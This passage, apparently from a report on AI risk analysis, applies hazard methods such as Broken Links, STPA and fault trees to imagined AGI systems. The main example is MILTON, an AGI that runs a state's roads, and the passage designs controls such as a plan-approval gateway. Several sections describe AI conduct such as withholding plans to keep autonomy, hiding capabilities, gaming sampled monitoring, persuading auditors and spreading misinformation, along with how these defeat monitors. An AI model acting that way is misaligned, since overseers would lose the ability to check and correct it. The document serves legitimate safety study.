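| Goals | Safety, efficiency, environment, economy | The same, plus access for people who cannot drive | MILTON would need information about journeys that people were unable to make |
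| Supervision | A team of specialists | No team | The task of managing the AGI would disappear |
| Reach | One state | Neighbouring states with their own systems | MILTON would have to negotiate over traffic that crosses the border |

They chose 2050 to fit the forecasts they cited for AGI's arrival, which ranged from 2040 to 2070. The other choices are plausible, but another group could easily have made different ones.

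Changing a single assumption can show why density is no guide to whether a system is safe. If the government disbanded the supervising team to save money, the task of managing the AGI would disappear, along with its two outgoing and two incoming links. The remaining four tasks would have 11 of 12 possible links, so the density would rise from 0.75 to 0.92. The system would look better connected by this measure, even though it had lost the only task that people monitor.

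The description of MILTON also leaves out its speed and number of copies. McLean and colleagues acknowledge that they did not address the risks of connecting MILTON to the internet, which is a large omission for a system that uses social media to influence road users.

They also acknowledge that nobody outside the team validated the model. One reason they give is that no experts are available, because as far as they know nobody is developing an AGI to manage roads. This is only partly convincing, because Dekker and Woods had no experts in free flight either, so they recruited working controllers and prepared them for the future rules. Traffic managers, police officers and ambulance dispatchers could test MILTON in the same way, perhaps by working through a day on which it stopped explaining its decisions.

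Basing the description on today's roads creates a harder limit. McLean and colleagues suggest that MILTON, as it learned more, might judge the road system too deadly, costly and polluting, and recommend eliminating it. A model of the tasks involved in running roads cannot represent that outcome.

### Why one imagined system is not enough

A designer who works from MILTON alone may end up with controls that suit only MILTON. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Relevant pre-AGI possibilities*, observes that people tend to imagine advanced AGI appearing in a world much like the present one, though almost everyone agrees that the world will have changed by then. One remedy he mentions is to reason in general terms that should hold whatever happens. The other is to brainstorm particular changes and check the reasoning against them.

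For MILTON, such a list might include the possibility that other organisations have AGIs too. An insurer's AGI could then search for ways to exploit MILTON's rules, or a freight company's could feed MILTON false trip data to get its lorries through faster. MILTON is the only AGI among the 33 actors, so the published model would not reveal either problem.

Describing several systems makes a flaw in a control more likely to show up. Suppose a control would fail in 30% of the systems that a company might plausibly end up with. One randomly chosen description of such a system has a 30% chance of exposing the flaw, and four independent ones have a 76% chance of exposing it. But descriptions are rarely independent. The eight researchers who created MILTON also wrote about the uncrewed combat aircraft mentioned earlier (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024). The two systems differ greatly in purpose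 and surroundings, but anything the researchers all tend to overlook could be missing from both descriptions.

It is therefore better to choose the descriptions for their differences, and particularly for differences in the assumptions on which the controls depend. The purchasing company could describe three systems:

- a single fast system that buys routine supplies within a spending limit
- 100 copies of a system that negotiate with suppliers' agents
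- a slow but brilliant adviser that buys nothing itself and makes recommendations to the managing director

Software that monitors the company's own log might work well for the fast system, but it would miss agreements the 100 copies reached with suppliers' agents elsewhere. It would also not flag the adviser, because the director would be the one placing the bad orders. A limit on each purchase would fail if the 100 copies split a large order among themselves. A standard term allowing the company to cancel any contract within 30 days would limit the damage in all three cases, if somebody noticed the problem in time.

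## Finding risks by removing links and functions from the description

A team that has described an imagined system can look for risks by removing something from the description and working out what would go wrong. The researchers who created MILTON, the imagined AGI that runs a state's roads, removed transfers of information. For their imagined combat aircraft, they also removed functions, values and physical objects.

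### Removing a transfer of information

Stanton and Harvey introduced the procedure for transfers of information in 2017, in *Beyond human error taxonomies in assessment of risk in sociotechnical systems*, and named it EAST Broken Links. They wanted an alternative to methods that start from a list of human errors. In their view, accidents in systems of people and machines happen mainly because information doesn't get from one part of the system to another. For example, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 after it left harbour with its bow doors open and nobody told the bridge.

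Analysts begin with the three EAST networks of tasks, actors and information. For each link between two tasks or two actors, they list the pieces of information that should pass along it. They then suppose that each piece in turn does not arrive, and record the consequences in a table. In Stanton and Harvey's version, the last column is for a measure that would deal with the problem. Analysts don't break the links between pieces of information, because any failure there comes from somebody or something not passing the information on or not using it.

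Their test case was a real Royal Navy operation that trains ships' crews by flying Hawk jets low over the sea to imitate missiles. This is dangerous because the Hawk has no radar altimeter to give its exact height above the water. An expert on the operation described it in two interviews and commented on drafts of the networks. The networks contained seven actors, ten tasks and 25 pieces of information. Breaking the 19 links between actors and the 12 between tasks produced 137 risks.

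One of those links runs from flying the aircraft to training the navy's crews, and it includes the aircraft's altitude. If the Hawk flies higher than a real missile would, the ship's crew practises against the wrong threat. The navy had raised the minimum height to protect its pilots, which moved some of the risk to the ship's crew. A list of possible pilot errors would probably not have revealed this.

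### The 363 risks in MILTON

For MILTON, four of the researchers worked out which of the 41 pieces of information should pass along each link. One analyst then broke the links and recorded the results, a second reviewed them, and the rest of the team revised the list until everyone agreed. They identified 363 risks, 141 from links between tasks and 222 from links between actors.

McLean and colleagues also labelled each risk with the kinds of harm it involved.

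| Label | Task links | Actor links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 65 | 118 | 183 |
| Efficiency | 51 | 81 | 132 |
| Public relations | 38 | 35 | 73 |
| Design | none reported | 26 | 26 |
| Environment | 7 | 14 | 21 |
| MILTON leaves human control | 11 | 10 | 21 |
| Economy | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| Compliance | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| MILTON preserves itself | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All labels | 185 | 303 | 488 |
| Risks | 141 | 222 | 363 |

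There are more labels than risks because one risk can have several. For example, if MILTON lacks information about the status of the connected vehicles, it cannot manage them safely or efficiently, so that risk counts in both the safety and efficiency rows. McLean and colleagues write that more than 80% of the risks relate to safety and efficiency. Adding those two rows and dividing by 363 gives 87%, but that counts a risk twice whenever it has both labels. Going by the published totals alone, the true share could be as low as about half.

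The counts also depend on how finely the team divided the information. MILTON's behaviour, plans, awareness and imagination (the courses of action it simulates) are four separate items, and the failure of each to reach the controllers is a separate risk. A team that combined them as "what MILTON is doing and considering" would have recorded one risk. The 73 risks to public relations, such as a failure to publish what the roads cost to run, are therefore not necessarily more likely or more serious than the 21 in which MILTON leaves human control, and nobody estimated the probability or severity of any of these risks.

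McLean and colleagues describe the damage to MILTON's ability to learn and improve as a core finding. They used separate labels for risks that would hold back improvement in MILTON, in the road system or in both. These labels add up to 141 for the task links and 221 for the actor links. If each risk received only one label, as the totals suggest, all but one of the 363 risks would hold back improvement somewhere. This is to be expected when a procedure takes information away from a system designed to learn from it, so the finding probably owes more to the procedure than to anything particular about MILTON.

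### When MILTON's plans do not reach its controllers

One of the 222 actor risks concerns the link from MILTON to the controllers who supervise it. This link should carry MILTON's plans, among other things. If the plans don't arrive, the controllers cannot compare what MILTON intends to do with what it is supposed to do. According to McLean and colleagues, the controllers would then not know what MILTON is planning and would be unable to keep an appropriate level of control.

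Suppose MILTON plans to relieve a motorway by sending lorries through a small town from eight o'clock the next morning. If the controllers received the plan overnight, they might notice that the route passes a school and cancel the plan. Without it, they would find out from the traffic cameras or the first complaints, when several hundred lorries were already on their way. They could still reverse the decision, but children would already have walked to school beside the lorries.

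How soon the controllers noticed would depend on who else kept them informed. The published scores for individual actors imply that controllers receive information from only about nine of the 32 other actors, the fourth-lowest number in the network, while insurers receive it from 27. If MILTON stopped reporting its plans, the controllers supervising it would have few other sources. McLean and colleagues do not discuss this, but anyone designing supervision for such a system should probably worry about it.

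The plans might fail to arrive for different reasons. A server might break down, or the plans might be so long that nobody could read them in time. MILTON might also withhold them because the controllers had rejected similar plans before. McLean and colleagues allow for both accidental and deliberate omissions, and suggest that MILTON might hide rising crash or emissions figures to avoid losing some of its autonomy. The controllers would not know the plans in any of these cases, but a spare server would help only with the breakdown. Stanton and Harvey acknowledge that EAST concentrates on the consequences of an action rather than its causes, so a designer has to add the causes before choosing a control.

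The label for these 21 risks is also a little misleading, because not all of them are ways for MILTON to escape human control. McLean and colleagues print six as examples, and MILTON might escape in only one. In that one, its intended goals are not passed from the task of managing the AGI to the task of operating it, so it may pursue goals of its own. The other five, including the missing plans, are failures to inform the controllers, who mostly lose their ability to supervise MILTON as a result, even though it might be behaving well.

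### Removing a function, a value or an object

Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes starts from an abstraction hierarchy, a diagram that links a system's purposes to the functions and equipment that serve them. Analysts suppose that one entry at a time is missing or has failed, then follow the links upwards to see which purposes are affected.

In the purchasing company example, analysts could first remove an object from the description, such as the list of approved suppliers. Without it, the system cannot compare offers properly, and the company pays too much. They could also remove a value, such as staying within the budget. The system then compares offers correctly and buys excellent goods, but spends the whole year's budget by March. Analysts who only removed messages could easily miss this risk, because the system might receive the budget every morning and give it no weight.

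In *Pathways to failure?*, Salmon had already tried using an abstraction hierarchy to predict collisions at railway level crossings. He sees it as an advantage that the diagram does not specify who performs each function, because analysts then have to look at how the parts depend on one another and cannot simply blame a driver.

### The imagined combat aircraft

In *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2022) applied Broken Nodes to an imagined uncrewed combat aircraft controlled by an AGI. They found a variety of risks and concluded that the most critical ones arise when the AGI pursues its goals at the expense of other values in the system, or when it becomes "super-intelligent" and people can no longer manage it, rather than when it performs poorly.

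In *When tomorrow comes*, their 2024 study of such an aircraft, Salmon and colleagues used Broken Nodes and Broken Links together. They sorted the risks into five categories:

- sub-optimal performance
- goal alignment
- super-intelligence
- over-control
- enfeeblement, a term AI researchers generally use for people losing abilities as they hand work over to machines

They think that the existing processes for designing defence equipment can manage most of the risks from sub-optimal performance. The other four categories need new controls, and conventional safety management has never had to deal with two of them, goal alignment and super-intelligence. These two would be awkward for safety engineers, who are used to looking for parts that do their job badly, such as an engine that stops or a sensor that gives a wrong reading. But an aircraft that destroyed its target by a route its commanders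 would never have approved might pass every test of its engines, sensors and aim.

By contrast, most of the labels on MILTON's risks are for safety and efficiency, and the examples under those labels mostly describe a system or its users doing worse for lack of data. A designer who relied on Broken Links alone could conclude that poor performance was the main danger, even though the procedure itself makes that result likely. The danger from super-intelligence, on the other hand, depends on assuming that the aircraft could become super-intelligent. Analysts can work out what would follow from that assumption, but they cannot find out whether it is true by removing entries from a diagram.

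People can also mistake an imagined result for an observed one. In 2023, a summary of a Royal Aeronautical Society conference described a "simulated test" of a drone assigned to destroy missile sites, with a human operator making the final decision. In this account, the drone attacked the operator when the operator refused permission. The software developer and blogger Willison (2023) reproduced the account and the later correction that it had been a thought experiment. The story illustrates a goal-alignment risk quite well, but it is not evidence that a drone has ever behaved this way.

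### What the procedures miss

Analysts can only remove links that they included in the description, so they would miss the danger in a channel that nobody knew about. During the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged messages through such a channel.

McLean and colleagues also acknowledge that leaving out links between actors other than MILTON hid some risks. For instance, a traffic controller might fail to tell the police about a closed road, and a patrol car might then take the wrong route to a crash scene. MILTON has no part in that exchange, although it might be responsible for the closure.

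A team could partly make up for this by running the procedure in reverse and asking what would happen if a missing link appeared. The 33 actors could have 1,056 links, and the published total is 546, which leaves 510 to check. According to McLean and colleagues, MILTON would probably have no direct connection to cyclists. If it acquired one, it could order individual cyclists off a road without the police or the media noticing. The team would still miss links to actors that nobody had listed, such as a second AGI.

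The same problem affects abilities. The MILTON team never specified how many copies of the system would run, so none of the 41 pieces of information concerns other copies. Removing any of them could not lead the analysts to the risk of two copies giving contradictory orders at the same junction. This is a good reason to complete the specification sheet, including the operating modes, before drawing the networks.

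Some dangers come from links that work. McLean and colleagues worry that MILTON could spread misinformation through social media and phone apps, perhaps in a campaign to get fallible human drivers off the roads. It might also influence insurers to raise those drivers' premiums. The researchers got these ideas by noticing how well connected the apps and social media were and considering what MILTON might do with them. A detailed description evidently helps with this kind of thinking too, but the formal procedure doesn't ensure that analysts will do it.

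Broken Links also treats information as either present or absent, although it might be late or false. A false plan could do more damage than a missing one, because controllers who receive nothing at least know that something is wrong.

Finally, the analysts break only one link at a time, although Stanton and Harvey note that accidents usually have several causes at once. If MILTON's plans failed to arrive, its controllers could still watch its behaviour, but without either they would have very little information. Stanton and Harvey recommend that future studies break several links together. Checking every pair of MILTON's 363 missing items would mean considering 65,703 combinations. It would be more practical to remove together everything that depends on the same equipment, since one fault could remove all of it.

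### How far to trust the results

The colleagues who checked the first analyst's list of MILTON's risks had all helped to build or review the networks. They were well placed to catch careless reasoning, but less likely to notice an actor the whole team had forgotten. Nobody outside the team checked the networks or the risks.

McLean and colleagues reply that members of the team developed EAST and Broken Links, and that the team has long experience of road safety research. They also present their list, with suitable modesty, as only a subset of the possible risks. They say they left out the internet connection because they were interested in what happens when information does not arrive, not in how it travels. These are fair replies for an exploratory study, but the team's knowledge of the methods does not make them reliable.

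In *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues had participants apply three methods, including EAST Broken Links, on two occasions. They measured how consistent each participant's results were and how well the results matched a reference analysis. Reliability and validity were both weak to moderate, with no statistically significant differences between the methods. Stanton helped invent Broken Links, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result. If the analyst who made the first pass over MILTON repeated it a few months later, the second list might well be noticeably different.

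The outside expert who corrected Stanton and Harvey's networks told them that pilots vary in what they report to the duty holder, the person accountable for the risk to life. This fits several of the risks in their table, and they regard the match as some support for the approach. But they write that nobody can know whether such an analysis is exhaustive, and that it is sensible to assume it isn't.

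In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat, Salmon and Goode tested a related method by comparing participants' lists of risks with an expert list. Individual participants did poorly, but the match improved significantly when the researchers pooled the participants' lists. Experts then examined the "false alarms", the risks that participants had named but the expert list lacked, and found that they might be credible after all. So a list from one skilled team can be incomplete even when researchers use it as the standard.

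A second team working independently on MILTON would presumably find some new risks. It would also make it possible to estimate how many risks neither team had found, in the way that biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If the teams find $n_1$ and $n_2$ risks, and $m$ of these appear on both lists, the estimated total is

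$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the second team found 300 risks, of which 200 were among the original 363. The estimated total would be 363 × 300 / 200, or about 545. The two lists together would contain 463 different risks, so about 82 would be missing from both.

This calculation assumes that the teams find risks independently and that every risk is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If both teams tend to notice the same risks, the overlap will be large and the estimate too low. The second team should therefore come from a different background, perhaps computer security or ambulance dispatch, and should draw its own networks from the written description of MILTON, because the original networks may have left things out. Adding more teams cannot make up for mistakes in the description itself, since every team relies on it.

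Comparing predictions with real events would be a harder test. Salmon recommended this for the study of level crossings, where there are actual collisions. MILTON will have no incidents unless somebody builds it, but researchers could try the procedure on AI systems that companies already run. They could choose a known incident, give documents describing the system before it happened to analysts who had not heard about it, and check whether the resulting list of risks included it. If it did not, the researchers could find out whether the analysts had overlooked a consequence or the documents had omitted a connection. They would need to decide beforehand what counts as a match, because some item on a list of 363 risks will resemble almost any incident if the comparison is loose enough.

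## Turning the risks found into controls

A team that has found 363 risks in MILTON still has to decide which controls to build. Broken Links helps only partly, because it traces the consequences of a missing message but not the causes. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed an approach that covers both. Her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as designed. A driverless lorry and a traffic light could both follow their instructions and still cause a crash if nobody had made sure that the instructions agreed.

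### From a loss to a safety constraint

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis that goes with this model. Analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that the people responsible for the system consider unacceptable. For the purchasing company, one loss is paying for goods it cannot use.

They then look for hazards, which are states of the system that lead to a loss under worst-case outside conditions. For example, the system might be placing orders that nobody can cancel in time. This does no damage if the supplier is lenient, but the company loses its money if the supplier ships immediately and refuses returns. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, which here is that somebody must be able to cancel every order before it ships.

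Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what, with commands running down and feedback running up. At the purchasing company, the reviewer can suspend the system, and the system sends the reviewer a log of its orders. In STPA, a command such as "suspend" is a control action. The analysts also note each controller's process model, which is what the controller believes about the thing it controls. If the reviewer believes that the system places 150 orders an hour when it places 15,000, the reviewer's process model is wrong.

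Any command can be unsafe in four ways:

- The reviewer does not suspend the system while it is buying the wrong goods.
- The reviewer suspends it while it is working well, and the factory runs out of parts.
- The reviewer suspends it at the wrong time, after the supplier has shipped.
- The reviewer suspends it for the wrong length of time, and restarts it before anyone has found the fault.

For each of these, analysts write causal scenarios of how it could happen. The reviewer might decide badly despite having accurate information, or decide sensibly from a log that is late or false. A correct command might also never reach the system, or reach it and have no effect. Each scenario then suggests a more exact constraint. If the log arrives late, for example, the company could require every order to appear in it within a minute. *RL-STPA* (2026), an adaptation of the method for AI systems that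 learn by trial and error, makes writing these requirements a separate final step.

### Losing control of an AI system

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses these ideas to examine how people might lose control of an AI system. Its control structure is a loop in which a human controller sends commands through an actuator, such as a software update or an emergency shutdown, to a process that contains the AI. The controller gets information back through a sensor, which may be a program or a person who checks samples of the AI's work. The paper covers only systems already in use, and leaves out regulators, groups of AIs working together and systems that improve themselves.

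The analysis covers what could go wrong in each part of the control loop because of the AI. The controller may decide too slowly to keep up with the AI, or the organisation may depend on it so heavily that nobody will switch it off. Managers may relax a safety rule after a period without accidents, even though the lack of accidents was only luck. The AI may pursue goals its developers did not intend and obey only the commands that do not interfere with those goals. The actuator may deliver a command late, and the AI may send misleading information to the sensor.

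Barrett and colleagues treat an unknown capability as an error in the controller's process model. The controller may underestimate the AI, because an ability emerged unexpectedly or the AI concealed it in testing, and so rely on controls designed for a weaker system. Overestimating the AI is also dangerous, since the controller may give it a job it cannot do.

In this framework, a specification sheet records what the controller believes, so a mistake in it can cause an accident, just as a faulty sensor can. The framework doesn't help designers estimate how large the mistake might be, but they can partly make up for this by running the analysis twice, once with the AI's capabilities at the bottom of their ranges and once with them at the top.

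The worked example is an imagined intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb threats. People check the agent by sampling both the conversations it flagged and those it did not. This works only if the agent cannot predict which conversations they will sample. In one scenario it can, so it follows its instructions in those conversations and the controllers conclude that it is reliable. In another, the agent has found better signs of a plot than the agency's list of terms. If a controller notices that it is ignoring the list and orders it to use the list again, the agency becomes more likely to miss an attack. Correcting a system is safe only if the controller understands the task better than the system does, and relying on this means making an assumption about the system's capabilities.

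Barrett and colleagues call it an open question whether their framework could apply to AGI. They point out that a chief executive already controls an organisation far more capable than any one person. This is only partly reassuring, because employees work at roughly the same speed as their boss, and Barrett and colleagues list speed among the ways an AI may differ. They suggest that if nobody could control such a system, its designers might at least learn from the exercise that they should not build it.

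### What STPA has found at AI companies

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, studied an AI company that gives research work to an AI agent it doesn't fully trust. Mylius started from another group's sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. STPA revealed causes of harm that the sketch had not made explicit. For instance, staff under pressure to finish their research might delay a shutdown, or the agent might persuade the person auditing its work to approve something harmful. Mylius lists false assumptions among the causes, such as that nobody could manipulate the auditor.

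The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding gaps in it is fairly weak evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found them. STPA may take only modest effort, though. In a Google pilot study that Mylius cites, two engineers used it part-time for five months and found defects. If they had done the analysis at the start, they would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. But that study concerned the reliability of an online service, which is a much more familiar problem than an untrustworthy AI.

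*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) analyses a generic AI developer, reconstructed from public documents, whose staff use an AI agent to write code. Two of the eight hazards it identifies concern the properties that a specification for a future system lacks. In one, the safeguards do not match the model's actual capabilities or autonomy. In the other, the system works faster than its overseers can detect a problem and intervene.

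Three constraints address the risk that a model's capabilities exceed its safeguards. The first is that the safeguards must match or exceed the model's capabilities at all times. The second is that if they don't, the company must detect this and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model to what they can cover. The third is that if the mismatch has already caused a loss, the company must halt the model, audit what it did, repair the harm, and keep it halted until tests show that the safeguards are adequate for the capabilities it has shown. The second constraint is the most useful to a designer who expects to be wrong, because it applies after the specification has failed.

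Their constraint on speed is that the time needed to detect and stop a harmful action must be shorter than the system's "operational velocity". This compares a time with a speed, so a designer would have to restate it. If the system takes $r$ actions an hour and people need $d$ hours to notice a problem and stop it, the system takes about $rd$ actions in the meantime. If the company could afford to undo $k$ actions, the constraint becomes

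$$rd \le k$$

Carlucci and colleagues mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes. With that delay, the purchasing system would take at least 75 actions before anyone stopped it if it were as slow as the company hopes, and at least 7,500 if it were as fast as the company fears.

Many of the causes they found would not show up in a test of the model. A shutdown command could come too late because the warning sat in a queue or the approval procedure was slow, even if nobody made a mistake and nothing broke. Using a companion method that looks at how ordinary variations combine, they found that replacing the model could immediately make the monitoring out of date, because the company had adjusted it to the old one. They also found that the developers' published frameworks give an executive team authority to expand a model's use before a full audit, but name no person or team with authority to reduce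 it.

They warn that they have not confirmed any of these problems at a real company, and that other analysts would probably draw a different control structure. They also used a language model to generate about 250 causal scenarios, which they then checked. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis, and finds that the tool has hazards of its own. For example, someone could steer its conclusions by tampering with the description of the system being analysed. A team that uses such a tool should therefore include it in the control structure.

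### Three places to put a control

A constraint defines what must not happen, but a designer still has to choose what will prevent it. Salmon's group at the University of the Sunshine Coast (UniSC) divides possible controls on AGI into three classes in *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence*, a UniSC web page about a three-year project to design and test controls of each kind.

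Controls on developers are meant to ensure that they create safe systems. The group gives no example, but a state could refuse to license MILTON until its developer had demonstrated an emergency shutdown. Controls inside the AGI include morals, common sense and decision rules, such as a rule that MILTON never sends heavy traffic past a school while children are arriving. Controls in the surrounding system include regulation, monitoring and infrastructure. For example, people could be required to approve MILTON's plans before the road equipment carries them out.

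Considering all three classes helps designers find controls they might otherwise overlook. A programmer, for example, may think first of rules inside the system, and a lawyer of licences. McLean and colleagues also conclude from their study of MILTON that such systems will need a diverse set of controls.

UniSC's page lists three publications from 2019 and 2020, none of which tests whether a proposed control works. One is the survey of human-factors methods that used the imagined AGI Prometheus, and the other two are articles for general readers. The group's later studies by Salmon and colleagues, of MILTON and of the combat aircraft, identify risks. The page may be out of date, but these publications support the general case for controls much better than they support any particular control.

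### A control for MILTON's missing plans

The risk that MILTON's plans do not reach its controllers illustrates all the steps from hazard to control (the details below are invented). The loss is that people are hurt or killed on the roads. The hazard is that MILTON is carrying out a plan its controllers have had no chance to judge. Inverting the hazard gives the constraint that MILTON must not carry out a plan until a controller has received and approved it.

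One candidate control is a gateway, a simple, separate computer that receives all of MILTON's commands to signs, signals and vehicles and forwards only those that belong to an approved plan. There is no time to wait for approval during a tunnel fire, so the controllers approve a set of emergency plans in advance.

This would deal with some of the causal scenarios but not others. If a server breaks down or MILTON withholds its plan, the gateway blocks the commands and the lorries stay on the motorway. If the plan arrives but is too long to read, or doesn't mention the school, a hurried controller may approve it and the gateway will let the lorries through. The designer could limit the length of plans so that controllers can read them, and run each plan through an independent traffic simulation to check for omissions.

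The gateway works only if MILTON has no other way to reach the road equipment. The controllers must also have time to judge every plan MILTON submits. If three controllers are on duty and each needs 20 minutes to judge a plan, they can handle nine an hour. If MILTON submitted 90 an hour, they would have two minutes for each. Finally, MILTON must be unable to write a dangerous plan that looks safe to a careful controller.

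Each of these assumptions needs a sign that would show it no longer holds. If a traffic signal changes without an entry in the gateway's log, MILTON may have found another route to it. A growing queue of plans means MILTON has become too fast for its controllers. The road authority could test whether the controllers can still judge the plans they read. Each month, it could take ten of MILTON's own plans, add a known danger to each and mix the altered plans in with the real ones.

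If the controllers normally catch 95% of these dangers, they would miss three or more of the ten in only about 1% of months. If MILTON's plans became so complicated that the controllers caught only 70%, they would miss three or more in 62% of months. If the authority treated three or more misses in a month as an alarm, it would have an 85% chance of noticing the drop within two months.

This test covers only dangers that people think to add, and MILTON may be able to hide one in a way nobody would think of. The authority could also compare the traffic predicted in each plan with the actual traffic. It would need its own traffic counters, since MILTON might otherwise supply both figures, and the result would come too late for the first lorries.

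### Recording what each control assumes

The gateway is not unusual in depending on assumptions about MILTON. The designer can keep a record of them for every control:

| Control | Class | Capability or operating mode assumed | Sign that the assumption has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence only after a demonstrated shutdown | Developers | MILTON responds on the roads as it did in the demonstration | A surprise drill takes longer than the demonstration |
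| Rule against heavy traffic near schools | Inside the AGI | MILTON still follows the rule after it has learned more | Roadside counters record lorries at the wrong hours |
| Gateway that requires approval | Surrounding system | At most nine plans an hour, which controllers can understand; no other route to the equipment | A queue of plans, missed dangers or unlogged changes |
| Switches that let police run junctions by hand | Surrounding system | MILTON cannot override the switches or talk the police out of using them | A junction changes while it is under manual control |

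Even a fund to compensate accident victims would assume a limit on how many people MILTON could hurt. But some assumptions are much safer than others. A switch that physically disconnects a junction from the network requires fewer assumptions than a rule that MILTON has to interpret, which is a good reason to prefer the switch where it is sufficient.

The designer then copies each assumption back to the specification sheet. Suppose the sheet gives MILTON's output as two to 200 plans an hour. The gateway fails above nine, so it covers only a small part of that range. The designer could plan for 67 controllers, cap MILTON at nine plans an hour or look for a different control. The assumption about other routes to the equipment may need a new line on the sheet, because nobody had a reason to ask about them before proposing a gateway. The specification and the controls therefore have to be developed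 together.

The record also helps when the developer installs a new version of MILTON. As Carlucci and colleagues found for monitoring, a replacement can invalidate a control immediately, before any of the signs can appear. Someone should check the assumptions before the new version takes over the roads, and agree in advance what will happen if an assumption no longer holds.

### What fault trees offer that STPA does not

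The record does not show which control the road authority should pay for first. The authority can work that out using fault trees, which trace a catastrophe back to combinations of causes, if it has probabilities to put in them. Anthony Barrett (not the Steve Barrett of the 2025 study) and Seth Baum used fault trees to model how a superintelligent AI might take control.

Suppose that without the gateway, lorries reach the school if the controllers fail to stop a dangerous plan and the police then fail to divert the traffic by hand. The controllers fail if the plan does not arrive or if they overlook the danger in it. For each dangerous plan, let the chance be 2% that it does not arrive, 5% that the controllers overlook the danger and 10% that the police fail. If these events are independent, the chance that the lorries get through is

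$$[1-(1-0.02)(1-0.05)] \times 0.10 \approx 0.0069$$

or about 0.7%. Halving the chance of a missing plan would reduce this to 0.6%. Halving the chance of an overlooked danger would reduce it to 0.45%, and halving the chance that the police fail would reduce it to 0.35%. If all three improvements cost the same, the authority should start with the police. An STPA analysis would list all three causes without showing this.

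The calculation assumes independence, which is particularly doubtful for a capable AI. If MILTON withheld plans on purpose and blocked the police whenever it did so, the chance would be about 2.5%, more than three times as high. Carlucci and colleagues rejected fault trees partly because the method traces accidents to failed parts and a clear triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have. They also considered adding up probabilities along a sequence of steps, but found no agreed way to divide a loss of control into steps, no past catastrophes to count and no reliable measurements of how AI systems tend to behave. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, also think fault trees alone may be too simple for catastrophic AI risks, but they give STPA the lowest of their three grades of recommendation.

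Without probabilities, a designer cannot rank the hazards or judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left the ranking to people inside AI companies, who can see how often things go wrong. STPA also assumes worst-case conditions for every hazard, so a designer who acted on all its results could spend as much on preventing a very rare combination of events as on preventing one that happens every week. A rough estimate of the chance of harm may still be enough to decide on a single control, if that chance is clearly above or below the control's cost divided by the loss from the harm.

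## Testing existing systems to replace assumptions with measurements

The ranges on a specification sheet and the probabilities in a fault tree are often guesses. If the system or something close to it already exists, testing it can replace some of these guesses with measurements. The purchasing company assumed a 50% chance that its next system would draft contracts too skilfully for its reviewer to check. It could instead test whether the reviewer can check contracts drafted by the best system now on sale, and use the result as the starting point for its estimate.

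### How a capability evaluation is built

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do. Its designers start with a threat, which for the purchasing company is a harmful clause that the reviewer misses, and then decide exactly what to test. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists operating conditions and system boundaries among the things to define before assessing a risk. If the company plans to connect the system to its archive of old contracts, a test without the archive would cover a different system from the one the company will use.

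The designers also need a set of tasks that stand in for the threat, such as drafting 40 contracts of varying difficulty. The next step is elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to get the system to show the most it can do. The testers might rewrite the instructions, supply good examples or allow several drafts. They could score the system by counting the contracts in which the reviewer misses a flaw that a panel of lawyers finds. Finally, professional buyers do the same tasks, because the company can't interpret a score of 70% without knowing whether an experienced person would get 40% or 95%.

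METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the non-profit tests AI models. The testers adjust their set-up on a small group of tasks, then measure performance on a larger, separate group to avoid tuning the set-up to the tasks used for measurement. They run each task six times. Software and staff flag runs in which the model may have cheated, and several people review those runs. The process typically takes at least one or two weeks, which is a noticeable part of the available time if the developer allows only two months between the first test and release.

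### Why a low score proves little

A test result is a lower bound on what a system can do. A system that fails a task may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it a poor prompt, the wrong tools or too little time.

How reassuring a low score is depends on how likely the test was to reveal the skill. Let $p$ be the chance, before the test, that the system has the skill, and $e$ the chance that a system with the skill would show it in the test. If a system without the skill always scores low, the chance that a low-scoring system has the skill anyway is

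$$\frac{p(1-e)}{p(1-e)+(1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 50%, this chance is 9% if the test reveals the skill 90% of the time, and 33% if it reveals the skill half the time. The purchasing company should hire outside lawyers whenever the chance exceeds 30%, so it should hire them after the weaker test despite the low score. A low score justifies keeping the reviewer only if $e$ is above about 57%.

Testers can easily overestimate $e$. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. People can solve all of them. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the games, tested it with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and manages its tools and memory. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness,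 which lets it carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, and the 12 scores range from 17.5% to 99.9%. With no reasoning, the model scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, its score fell to 17.5% with a little reasoning. A tester who tried only one of these settings could have concluded that the model was anywhere from weak to nearly perfect.

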